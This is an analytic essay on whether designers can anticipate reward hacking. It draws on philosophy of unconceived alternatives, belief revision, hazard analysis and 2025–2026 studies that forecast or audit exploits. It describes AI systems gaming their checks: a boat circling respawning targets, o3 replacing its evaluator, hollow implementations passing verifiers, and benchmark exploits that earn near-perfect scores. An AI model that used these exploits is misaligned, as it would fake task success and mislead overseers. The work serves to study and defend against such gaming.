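Scientists often settle on a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported about as well as the theories they accepted. He concluded that they are probably still failing. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) quotes a passage in which he expects future scientists to regard some alternatives that no one has thought of yet as absolutely fundamental. *What you don’t know can’t hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes Stanford's argument as combining two older ones, that evidence can fit more than one theory and that many successful past theories turned out to be false.

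Box surfing may have been unconceived, in Stanford's sense, even for a designer who had listed "simulator bugs". One reason to think so comes from Pierre Duhem, whom Wenmackers and Romeijn quote. In 1906 he asked whether light had to be either particles or waves, or whether it might be something else altogether. He was right to ask, but asking did not make him a discoverer of the modern theory of light.

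However, "simulator bug" is more informative than "something else" because it makes a testable prediction, which Duhem's question did not. A designer can run the learned behavior in a second simulator. If it stops working there, she has evidence of a bug in the first simulator, even if she doesn't know what the bug is.

I think the answer depends on what the designer is trying to do. OpenAI's team assumed that a high score meant a well-run race. If the designer considers only that the boat races well or that it races badly, a high score rules out the second and leads her to a false conclusion. Even the general warning would have blocked this inference, because a boat that collects points without racing can also score high, and the designer would have had to watch the boat to find out whether it was racing. Anyone who took the warning seriously had therefore conceived the alternative well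 enough to interpret the score, but not well enough to change the game before training, since nothing in the warning pointed to reappearing targets.

Stanford's historical argument also faces an objection that matters for designers. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) builds on an earlier argument that a record of missed alternatives across science is not evidence of a missed alternative in any particular domain. Those who accept a theory must instead show that there are probably no plausible alternatives left to find. Similarly, seven anecdotes about surprised designers don't show that an eighth designer's list has a gap. But she needs some reason to think it complete, such as a long, unsuccessful search for loopholes in her environment.

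### Splitting an entry or adding one

Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating on evidence, applies only to possibilities a designer has already considered, and it can never raise a probability from zero. It therefore doesn't determine what her existing probabilities should become when she learns of an exploit she hadn't considered.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a list of possibilities can grow. In their example, you are wondering which film a cinema will show, and you have considered French and German films, thrillers and comedies. If you realize that the language might be easy or difficult, you split possibilities you already had, which is refinement. If you realize that the film might be a drama, you add a possibility that nothing on your list covered, which is expansion.

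In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a single rule for both, which they called Reverse Bayesianism. It requires the ratios between the old probabilities to stay the same. If you thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, you should still think so after remembering that dramas exist. The philosopher Richard Bradley defended much the same rule in 2017, reasoning that if you set the new possibilities aside, your beliefs about the old ones should be what they were before.

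To illustrate the rule, suppose a designer's list has no entry for tampering with the grader. She may split "simulator bug" into finer kinds, or she may discover the missing entry and give it a probability of 0.20.

| Possibility | Before | After refinement | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns the intended goal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Steps along the way pay better than finishing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
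| Simulator bug | 0.30 | 0.30 in total | 0.24 |
| – Agents push themselves along in midair | | 0.10 | |
| – Objects pass through walls | | 0.10 | |
| – Any other simulator bug | | 0.10 | |
| Tampering with the grader | | | 0.20 |

Refinement leaves the old probabilities unchanged and requires only that the parts add up to the whole. Expansion reduces every old probability by the same fraction, here a fifth, so their proportions remain 6 to 1 to 3. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities. Here, it doesn't specify how to divide the 0.30 or explain why the new entry should get 0.20.

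If the exploit turns out to be midair pushing, the designer had already assigned a probability of 0.30 to a category that includes it, and evidence of a simulator bug could have raised that probability before she knew the mechanism. But if the exploit is tampering with the grader, she had assigned it zero probability, and no evidence could have changed that until someone added grader tampering to her list of hypotheses.

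Steele and Stefánsson deny that the rule holds in general. Suppose the designer searches her simulator to split "simulator bug" into specific bugs, and finds so many ways for objects to behave wrongly that 0.30 now seems too low. Under reverse Bayesianism, she should keep the old ratios. Its defenders can reply that she has not only thought of new possibilities, which shouldn't change the ratios, but also learned facts about the simulator, which may change them in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the two can't be separated like this. When the list grows, a new set of possibilities replaces the old one, and the designer's understanding of "simulator bug" changes with it, so there is no clear line between the beliefs that the discovery affects and those it doesn't.

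Their objection seems right for real systems, because someone inspecting one will rarely discover a possible exploit without learning something about how likely it is. A discovery can even rule out an old possibility, and a later version of the economists' model, by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, allows for this. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) draws a more limited lesson from counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He thinks we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we need a rule for extending beliefs to it. A designer can sensibly start with fixed ratios and abandon them when she has a reason.

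de Canson challenges the distinction between refinement and expansion itself. On the orthodox Bayesian view, the full space of possibilities never changes, so a catch-all was there all along and every discovery splits something. De Canson also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between catch-alls and ordinary hypotheses. We might say that people understand a hypothesis if they would recognize a case of it. But the person with the wrapped book would easily recognize a book that was neither a novel nor poetry.

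The general warning passes the same test. A designer who has written that "the score may rise without the task being done" would recognize nearly any exploit when she saw it, even if she couldn't have given an example beforehand. If a reviewer counts that warning as an entry on the designer's list, every exploit will refine the list rather than expand it. To find out whether a surprising exploit exposed a gap, the reviewer has to set aside entries that would cover any exploit and check whether one of the others covers this one.

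## Predicting outcomes and rates without naming the behavior

The general warning covers every exploit, so no exploit can prove it wrong. But a forecast that doesn't name the behavior can still be informative if it names an outcome or a rate that might not occur. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He believes Garry Kasparov is a better player than some other grandmaster, but he doesn't play well enough to tell their moves apart. In any position, his best guess at the next move would be the same for both players.

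A spectator who predicts that Kasparov will win a chess game is predicting only how the game will end. Far too many final positions would count as a win to list them all, but the prediction can still be proved wrong because it also rules out a vast number of positions. Suppose one spectator gives Kasparov an 80 percent chance of winning each game and another gives him 40 percent. Each win then favors the first spectator's estimate by 2 to 1, and ten wins in a row favor it by 1,024 to 1, even though neither spectator predicted any moves.

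Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows his friend wants to get there and drives well enough.

### Knowing the goal but not the route

The designers of the CoastRunners experiment knew less than this passenger. They could safely have predicted a high score, but to predict that the boat wouldn't finish the race, they would have needed some reason to think that another way of playing scored more than finishing and that training would find it.

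Yudkowsky calls the overlooked alternative an unforeseen maximum. A designer goes through the behaviors she can think of, finds that the one she wants scores highest, and expects the system to choose it. The system searches a larger set, which may contain something that scores higher.

At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for finding ways to compress what it observes, and expected such an AI to pursue science and art. Yudkowsky objected that it could instead build a device that encrypts very regular data and then reveals the key. The data would look random at first and compress to almost nothing once the AI had the key, so the AI would get a large reward without learning anything about the universe. Schmidhuber could check this objection because it named a specific behavior, rather than saying only that some other option might score higher.

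Sometimes nobody can name the behavior. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes systems whose possible strategies don't all fit in an observer's mind. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she can be sure it won't knock the board over. In the strong form, people wouldn't recognize the strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone from the 11th century, for example, wouldn't see how a sketch of an air conditioner could cool a house. The boat's strategy wasn't like this, because anyone who had seen a sketch of it circling three reappearing targets would have understood how it scored.

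Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that people can't predict what a system smarter than any person will do. If someone could predict all its decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption. At most, this rules out predicting every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict the overall result. The proof also doesn't apply to the CoastRunners agent, which was no smarter than its designers. Yudkowsky's explanation fits that agent better. He points out that a less capable system can still surprise people by searching among options they find hard to explore, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms describe this kind of search.

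An outcome can also be predictable when no goal is involved. When the website LessWrong reran Yudkowsky's chess essay in 2012 as *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that anyone can predict that many tosses of a fair coin will come out close to half heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss. This prediction relies on knowing a rate, whereas the one about Kasparov relies on knowing his goal. A forecaster who doesn't know a system's goal can therefore still predict outcomes from known rates.

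### Easy calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, make a much larger prediction of the first kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they distinguish between "hard calls" about details that may be unknowable and "easy calls" about where events lead. Nobody can foresee which moves the chess engine Stockfish will make, but it will beat any human. They consider it just as easy to predict that a superhuman AI would destroy humanity, though they can't predict its strategy.

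Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the book doesn't predict when anyone will build superintelligence, which methods will produce it, or what steps it would take against people. His example of an easy prediction is that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, even though nobody can follow its molecules. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, likes this starting point but objects that comparisons with physics suggest the same confidence we have in natural laws.

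His objection seems right to me. It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt, or that Stockfish or Kasparov will win, because people have watched countless ice cubes melt and both players had long records of winning before anyone used them as examples. Superintelligence has no such record, so confidence in a prediction about it has to come from the argument that its goals will differ from ours and that it will be able to pursue them.

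### The charge of emptiness

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is empty as well as overconfident. They founded Mechanize, which critics accuse of helping to bring about the disaster the book describes. They write that a theory of how AI training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming, after every new development, that their theory had always allowed for it.

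Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss present systems, but they think friendly behavior is weak evidence of a chatbot's goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could be equally suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory "would most naturally predict" that today's AI systems plot to kill everyone, yet people rarely catch them doing so. This argument seems inconsistent with their charge that the theory is empty. If ordinary friendly behavior counts against the theory, then the theory does make predictions about present systems, and some of them have failed. Barnett and colleagues could reply that it would make such predictions if its defenders stopped reinterpreting it. But that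 is a complaint about the defenders, who could address it by writing down in advance which observations would change their minds.

Defenders of the book can also reply that a forecast is testable only against a particular rival. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold under a full load, but both expect it to carry light traffic safely. Years of light traffic won't show who is right, and the engineer who trusts the bridge has made no more testable predictions than the one who doesn't. I think this answers the charge that the forecast is empty, since a full load could prove either engineer wrong. But it doesn't justify great confidence on either side, and it helps little if the only decisive test is to drive the full load across.

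The critics don't object to warnings about specification gaming. They name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because it already happens in existing systems. It also happens often enough to measure its rate, which makes a different kind of forecast possible. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts guesses about the probability of an AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. He couldn't say which children would die, but anyone with the same records could check his figure.

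### When hacking reaches half of the answers

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) applied this kind of forecast to language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. They wanted to predict, before a training run, the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers involve reward hacking.

The training environments contained two known loopholes. In one, the model could supply its own, weaker version of the test that its program had to pass. In the other, the model could earn full reward by passing a few examples printed in the problem, so it could memorize their answers. A detector written for each loophole labeled every program as correct, hacking or other, where "other" mostly meant code that failed.

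Deng and colleagues found that a model that already hacks more often before training doesn't always reach the onset sooner. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled for each problem and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) all affected when the onset came. The timing also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

SimHack ignores the billions of numbers inside the model. For each programming problem, it stores only the probabilities of a correct, a hacking and an other answer, which it first estimates from answers sampled before training. At each simulated step, it randomly draws a batch of answers according to these probabilities and then updates the probabilities by a rule of this form:

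new probabilities ∝ α(B) × old probabilities + β(B)

B is the batch of sampled answers, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a hack that earns a high reward on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. An answer has more influence the further its reward is from the average for the same problem, because the actual training method works that way.

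The working version of the rule tracks changes in log odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the logarithm of the odds of a hacking answer against an other answer. Without a smoothing term that the program also uses, each step gives:

new Δ = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

Here η reflects the learning rate, and A and b correspond to α and β. A multiplies Δ, which starts at 0, so the first change comes entirely from b. Once Δ has grown, A makes it grow faster.

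For example, the untrained model might give 20 percent correct answers, 1 percent hacks and 79 percent other answers on a single problem. This example sets η to 1 and holds A and b at 0.1, although both change with every batch in SimHack. It also holds the ratio of correct to other answers constant. A second, slower setup starts with 20 percent correct answers, 4 percent hacks and 76 percent other answers, but its A and b are 0.05.

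| Step | Hacking, starting at 1% (A = b = 0.1) | Hacking, starting at 4% (A = b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| 15 | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| 19 | 62.7% | 16.1% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 53.6% |

The setup that starts with less hacking reaches the onset at step 19, and the other reaches it at step 30. For the first ten steps, someone who looked only at the current rates would have picked the wrong setup as the greater risk.

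SimHack learns its versions of A and b from real training runs, called reference runs. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs in all and used some of them in their main test. They fitted the program to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training setups. For each setup, they compared 100 simulated runs with real runs they had left out of the fitting.

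On average, the predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3 percent, or about 23 steps if hacking took over at step 200. The program also ranked the setups from early to late onset quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Deng and colleagues compared this with carrying out five real runs of each setup and using their median to predict the onset in five others. That gave an average error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulation did better than the real runs because the onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is a noisy estimate.

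The average error makes the program look slightly better at timing onsets than it is. In one of the eight setups, the error was exactly zero both for SimHack and for the five real runs. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset whenever hacking never reaches half, so it probably never did in that setup. Predicting that hacking won't take over is a success, but it doesn't show how well the program predicts when an onset will happen. The average error for the other seven setups is 12.9 percent.

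The forecasts were good enough to help delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used the program to choose four orderings of the training problems, then trained real models with them. Hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orderings. One of the ordinary orderings put easy problems first, a common choice in training, and hacking became dominant earlier with it than with many of the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct answers are left to compete with the hacks.

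To make these forecasts, someone had to know about each loophole and write a detector for it, but nobody had to predict what a hacking program would look like. The hardest part of foresight was therefore already done. SimHack cannot discover a third loophole. If the model found one that let failing code earn the reward, the detector would put those answers under "other". If it found a way to fool the full set of hidden tests, the simulation would count those answers as correct and the new exploit as progress on the task.

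### Which exploits emerge

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI tried to forecast which types of exploit a model would learn. Its researchers used programming problems whose automatic checkers each had one deliberate flaw, and each problem included a hint with enough information to exploit that flaw. They trained a language model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of some exploit types and tested it on others. They wanted to predict from the first few saved versions of the model whether it would eventually use a given type in more than 10 percent of its answers.

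Early in training, exploits are so rare that thousands of ordinary answers may contain none. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for the increase. They began the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit and let the model continue. They weighted each resulting exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the model would have written those opening words itself and q is the probability that the process supplying them would have chosen them.

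Suppose the supplying process writes a certain opening 10 percent of the time, the model would write it once in 100,000 answers, and half of the answers that begin with it end in an exploit. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 have the opening and 50 end in an exploit. Each exploit is weighted by the model's probability of writing the opening divided by the supplying process's probability, which is 0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001. The estimated probability of an exploit is therefore 50 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 5 in a million. Without the supplied openings, the researchers would need about 200,000 answers to see one such exploit.

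The openings came from a second copy of the model. EleutherAI trained this copy on exploit solutions with the reasoning left out, then had it write its own reasoning and used the first few words. The copy had learned to exploit the checkers, but its reasoning still resembled the original model's. Openings written by Claude, a different company's model, led to exploits much less often.

The method poorly estimated how often the model exploited the checkers. At the first saved version, it gave a rate of about 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. At a later version, it gave an exploit probability of 1.4, which is impossible. The researchers had more success when they used the slope of the estimates over the first few saved versions to predict which exploit types would pass 10 percent.

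A type passed the threshold in 6 cases and didn't in 10. Pairing each of the 6 with each of the 10 gives 60 pairs. The researchers' measure, called AUC, is the share of pairs in which the method gives the higher score to the case that passed. By the second cutoff they tried, still early in training, the method ranked all 60 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1.00.

EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Only two of the ten negative cases came from the model that had trained on exploits. The other eight came from models trained on other material, which never learned to exploit the checkers. A rule based only on whether a model had trained on exploits would have ranked 48 of the 60 pairs correctly and tied on the other 12, for an AUC of 0.90 with each tie counted as half. The perfect score therefore beats this rule only on the 12 pairs that involve the two negative cases from the exploit-trained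 model, and EleutherAI agrees that two cases are too few to support a confident conclusion.

The results of this training were also easier to predict than those of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model to imitate finished exploits, so it never had to find one by trial and error. The exploit types in the test were new to the model, but the problems had the same style and format as those it had trained on.

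To find out why the early estimates were so low, the researchers searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Saved version | Exploits examined | Share with no such word |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

Most early exploits came from reasoning that looked innocent and happened to end in code that wrongly passed the checker. The supplied openings made the model think about exploits from the start, so the estimate left out this most common route. In the earlier example, if ordinary reasoning led to exploits in one answer out of 1,000, the true rate would be about 200 times the estimate of 5 in a million.

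A word search is a crude test, because a model could plan an exploit without using any of these words. But if EleutherAI is right that early exploits looked accidental and later ones deliberate, a designer who watches only for signs of deliberate cheating will miss many early exploits. An early exploit would also be weak evidence that the model tends to look for loopholes.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

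Whether a broad forecast can fail depends more on its wording than on how much of the behavior it describes.

| Forecast | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| The score may rise without the task being done | Nothing, since "may" allows for either result |
| In this run, the score will rise without the task being done | The score doesn't rise, or it rises because the system does the task |
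| At least half of the answers will use this known loophole by step 200 | The share stays below half through step 200 |
| This type of exploit will pass 10 percent of answers before training ends | It never passes 10 percent |
| If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die | Someone builds it that way and people survive |

Changing "may" to "will in this run" turns the general warning into a forecast that can fail, without adding any detail about the exploit. A designer who isn't certain can give a probability instead. One run can't refute a forecast of 70 percent, but if she gives 70 percent for each of 100 runs and the exploit appears in only 20, her forecasts were much too high. The forecast about superintelligence can also fail, but it can't be tested over repeated trials, and if it is right, no one will survive to record the result.

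Scoring these forecasts also depends on recognizing the outcome. If an exploit fooled the check for whether the system did the task, a correct forecast would look wrong. Scorers should therefore use a check that played no part in training, such as reading a random sample of the answers.

A designer can predict that exploits she hasn't thought of will turn up. She might predict that two reviewers who each read 500 answers from her next ten runs will find at least one exploit that fits none of the specific entries on her list. This prediction names no behavior, category or mechanism, but it can be wrong, because she fixes the list and the amount of searching in advance. If such predictions keep coming true, she should keep people reading answers even when her detectors find nothing. But to fill a gap in her list before training starts, she still has to think of a specific exploit.

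## Turning a category into specific candidates

A list that includes "simulator bugs" or "grader tampering" might help a designer think of a specific exploit. An entry could make her examine a part of the system she would otherwise have skipped, or help her find more exploits once she is looking there. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people use such lists, and in 2026 several teams had AI agents search instead.

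### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. It had six branches for particular causes, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Others did the same with a tree that lacked three of the six particular causes.

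Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't change why cars fail to start, so "all other problems" should have taken over the missing shares.

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| All seven branches | 8% | |
| Three branches removed | 14% | 47% |
| The other three removed | 23% | 61% |

The branches missing from the first shortened tree had a combined share of 39 percent, but only about 6 percentage points moved to "all other problems". In the second tree, about 15 of 53 points moved. The participants spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced mechanics also allowed too little for missing branches, although they did better than the students.

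Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show. They may file a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as by counting a broken starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people came up with. They treat the first explanation, that some causes come to mind more easily than others, as a broad threat to such judgments.

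A designer whose list lacks grader tampering is in much the same position as someone with the shorter tree. She will probably underestimate how likely the catch-all is and may stop searching too early.

### Splitting an entry into parts

Splitting an entry also changes how likely it seems. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If someone compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A, her judged probability of H is

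P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence she can think of for each description. Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts usually raises its support, because the list brings to mind cases she would have overlooked.

Suppose a designer's support for "the high score comes from a simulator bug" is 20, and her support for "the robot has learned to walk" is 60. She gives the bug a probability of 20/80, or 25 percent. A colleague then rewrites the first description as "the robot pushes itself along in midair, or it passes through walls, or it uses some other simulator bug". If the three parts have support of 12, 10 and 8, their total is 30, and the probability of a bug rises to 30/90, or 33 percent, even though nothing about the simulator has changed. If the colleague had instead listed different ways of learning to walk, the probability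 of a bug would have fallen.

Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the parts' judged values exceeds the whole's by less when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. A designer might therefore do better to ask how many of 100 runs would exploit a bug than how probable the exploit is. Their theory implies that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its only alternative add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the total was sometimes above 1 and sometimes below it.

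Splitting an entry into parts may correct a designer's underestimate of a risk, or make her overestimate a risk she had judged correctly. Somebody first has to think of the parts, and in the example the colleague supplied them.

### Cues and variety

Memory research offers a clue about whether naming a category helps people think of its members. In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had high-school students memorize lists of words grouped by category. Students who saw the category names again during the test recalled more words because they remembered words from more categories. But when they remembered any words from a category, they recalled about as many from it as students who didn't see the names.

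Inventing an exploit differs from recalling a word, but a brainstorming experiment found a related pattern. In 2002, Bernard Nijstad, Wolfgang Stroebe and Hein Lodewijkx showed participants other people's ideas while they came up with their own. Participants made more varied suggestions when the ideas they saw came from many categories, and more suggestions within each category when the ideas came from only a few.

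If the same holds for designers, seeing "grader tampering" on a list should make someone who would have overlooked the grader think about it. These results don't suggest that the label alone would help someone already examining the grader.

### Guide words for a boat race

Safety engineers use several methods to get from a general worry to particular failures, including the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team divides the plant into parts and states what each part should do. It then combines each statement with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to produce possible deviations. For a pipe that should carry coolant into a tank, these would be no flow, more flow and reverse flow. The team looks for causes of each deviation, works out the consequences, and checks whether anything already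 prevents them.

The same steps work for the CoastRunners scoring rule. The boat is meant to hit targets as it follows the course to the finish.

| Guide word | Deviation | What the designer should check |
|---|---|---|
| No | The boat hits no targets | Does finishing earn anything by itself? |
| More | It hits more targets than a normal race offers | Can the same target give points again? |
| Less | It hits fewer targets than a slow boat | Does racing fast lower the score? |
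| As well as | It hits targets and also crashes | Do crashes cost anything? |
| Part of | It covers only part of the course | Does it lose anything by not finishing? |
| Reverse | It goes the wrong way | Do targets still count? |
| Other than | Something else sets off a target | Do those points go to the boat? |

The designer can find the mechanism by asking how a boat could hit more targets. The course might have more than she counted, or targets might reappear after they are hit. She tests the game, sees that they reappear, and finds no rule that limits the points. She now knows enough to make each target give points only once.

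To predict the circling in the lagoon, she still needs the map and some arithmetic. Suppose a normal race takes 120 seconds and passes 20 targets worth 100 points each, for 2,000 points in total. Three of the targets are close enough together that a boat can circle them in 12 seconds, and each reappears within 10 seconds. A boat that circles earns 300 points every 12 seconds, or 3,000 in the time of a normal race, and it can keep going. A program could check all 1,140 ways to choose three targets out of 20 and identify the most profitable loop. The designer can therefore use HAZOP to identify the mechanism, then find the lagoon loop by a further search once she knows what to calculate.

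The table was written with the outcome already known. A team without that knowledge would have to follow up all seven guide words for this rule and for every other part of the game. Some exploits also depend on combinations of features. In hide-and-seek, "as well as" could suggest an agent that grabs a box as well as standing on it, which is close to box surfing. But a simulator with 20 such features has 190 pairs, and the team would have to take that unusual pair seriously enough to try it.

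System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the commands that control a system. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then check four ways in which a command could be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give the command when the system needs it.
- It gives the command when doing so is dangerous.
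- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. In o3's programming contest, the important command was the evaluator's report of success. For that command, the second entry gives "it reports success for a program that doesn't work". The analysts would then look for causes, such as weak tests or a model that can replace the evaluator, which is what o3 did. As with HAZOP, the general words produce a question, and the analysts have to inspect the system to answer it.

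### Search without a list

An AI agent can try many more candidates than a team can in a meeting. Bercovich and colleagues used such a search to build *Terminal Wrench*, the dataset of exploits they released in April 2026. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line and a program called a verifier checks the result. They then turned the general warning into an instruction, added to each task, to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended.

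Bercovich and colleagues ran over 40,000 trials, an average of more than 21 per task, with several models and several versions of the instruction. A language model judged the results and found at least one apparent exploit in 395 tasks. The researchers then searched those tasks more thoroughly. After automated classification and some manual checks, they confirmed that 331 of the original 1,860 tasks, about 18 percent, were exploitable.

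In this second stage, three models received the same version of the instruction, but they responded differently.

| Model | Trials | Confirmed exploits | Honest solutions | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 1,495 | 38 | 630 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 |

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the exploits into 11 categories only after the search, so the categories can't have guided it. They gave each exploit almost 1.8 labels on average. The most common label, "hollow implementation", went to 2,243 of the 3,632 exploits. It means a solution that passes the tests but contains no real logic, which is close to restating the general warning.

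The search therefore did most of the narrowing from category to specific candidates that we can observe. The models may still have used categories of their own, since their training text probably included descriptions of earlier exploits. Bercovich and colleagues don't compare the different versions of the instruction, so we can't tell from their results whether a more detailed one would have helped find more.

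### When a complete list saves no time

How much a list helps a searcher depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose exactly one of 4,096 possible behaviors fools a grader, and the behaviors divide evenly into four categories. If she tries them in random order, she needs about 2,048 attempts on average. If someone tells her the right category, she needs about 512. If she only has a list of all four categories, she still needs about 2,048, because the behavior could be in any of them.

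A complete list of categories helps a searcher who would have missed one, but it saves no time for a searcher who would have covered them all. If she would have searched only three of the four categories, the list raises her chance of finding the exploit from 75 percent to 100 percent, provided she has time for every attempt. The students got this kind of help from the category names.

### An audit that follows a list

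Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied past cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes, such as poor separation between the agent and its evaluator. They then built BenchJack, a tool that gives this list to a coding agent. The agent maps how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for flaws in each class, and builds an exploit to test what it finds.

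BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of the ten, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The flaws these exploits used fell into six of the eight classes. But the agent recorded its findings under the classes it had been following, so the 219 flaws don't show that eight classes are enough.

BenchJack could exploit nearly every task in Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks, while Terminal Wrench includes only 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack looked for flaws in the scoring machinery that all the tasks share, and one such flaw can make all of them exploitable. Terminal Wrench contains exploits that are specific to each task, so the difference should not be credited to the list.

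Some entries in BenchJack's accompanying 30-question checklist work like guide words. In one, designers ask of every input the scorer reads, "what if the agent controlled this?" In another, they submit empty answers to every task and investigate any score above zero. A designer can find a mechanism that nobody has described before by following these instructions, whereas the class name "evaluation logic gaps" would give her much less guidance on what to check.

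Repairs were less reliable than the first round of discoveries. The original exploits almost stopped working after one round of patches. But when Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. For example, BenchJack could often get around the patch when the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process. Fixing a known exploit may therefore leave in place the mechanism that made it possible.

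### Better searchers and better information

Different searchers can get very different results from the same instructions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The models saw the tests and the beginning of the correct fix, and had to propose other changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan's description of the procedure includes no list of exploit categories.

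Claude Sonnet 4 found an exploit in 22.4 percent of the tasks. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 57.8 percent on average over three runs. Rajan counted a change as an exploit if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on some input. Some of those changes may have been valid alternative fixes. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fell to 8.2 and 21.8 percent.

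When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the beginning of the correct fix, its rate fell to 32.0 percent. In those runs, 28 of the 91 changes that passed the tests were the correct fix. For some small bugs, the easiest way to pass the tests is to solve the problem, so an audit has to check that a supposed exploit is actually an exploit.

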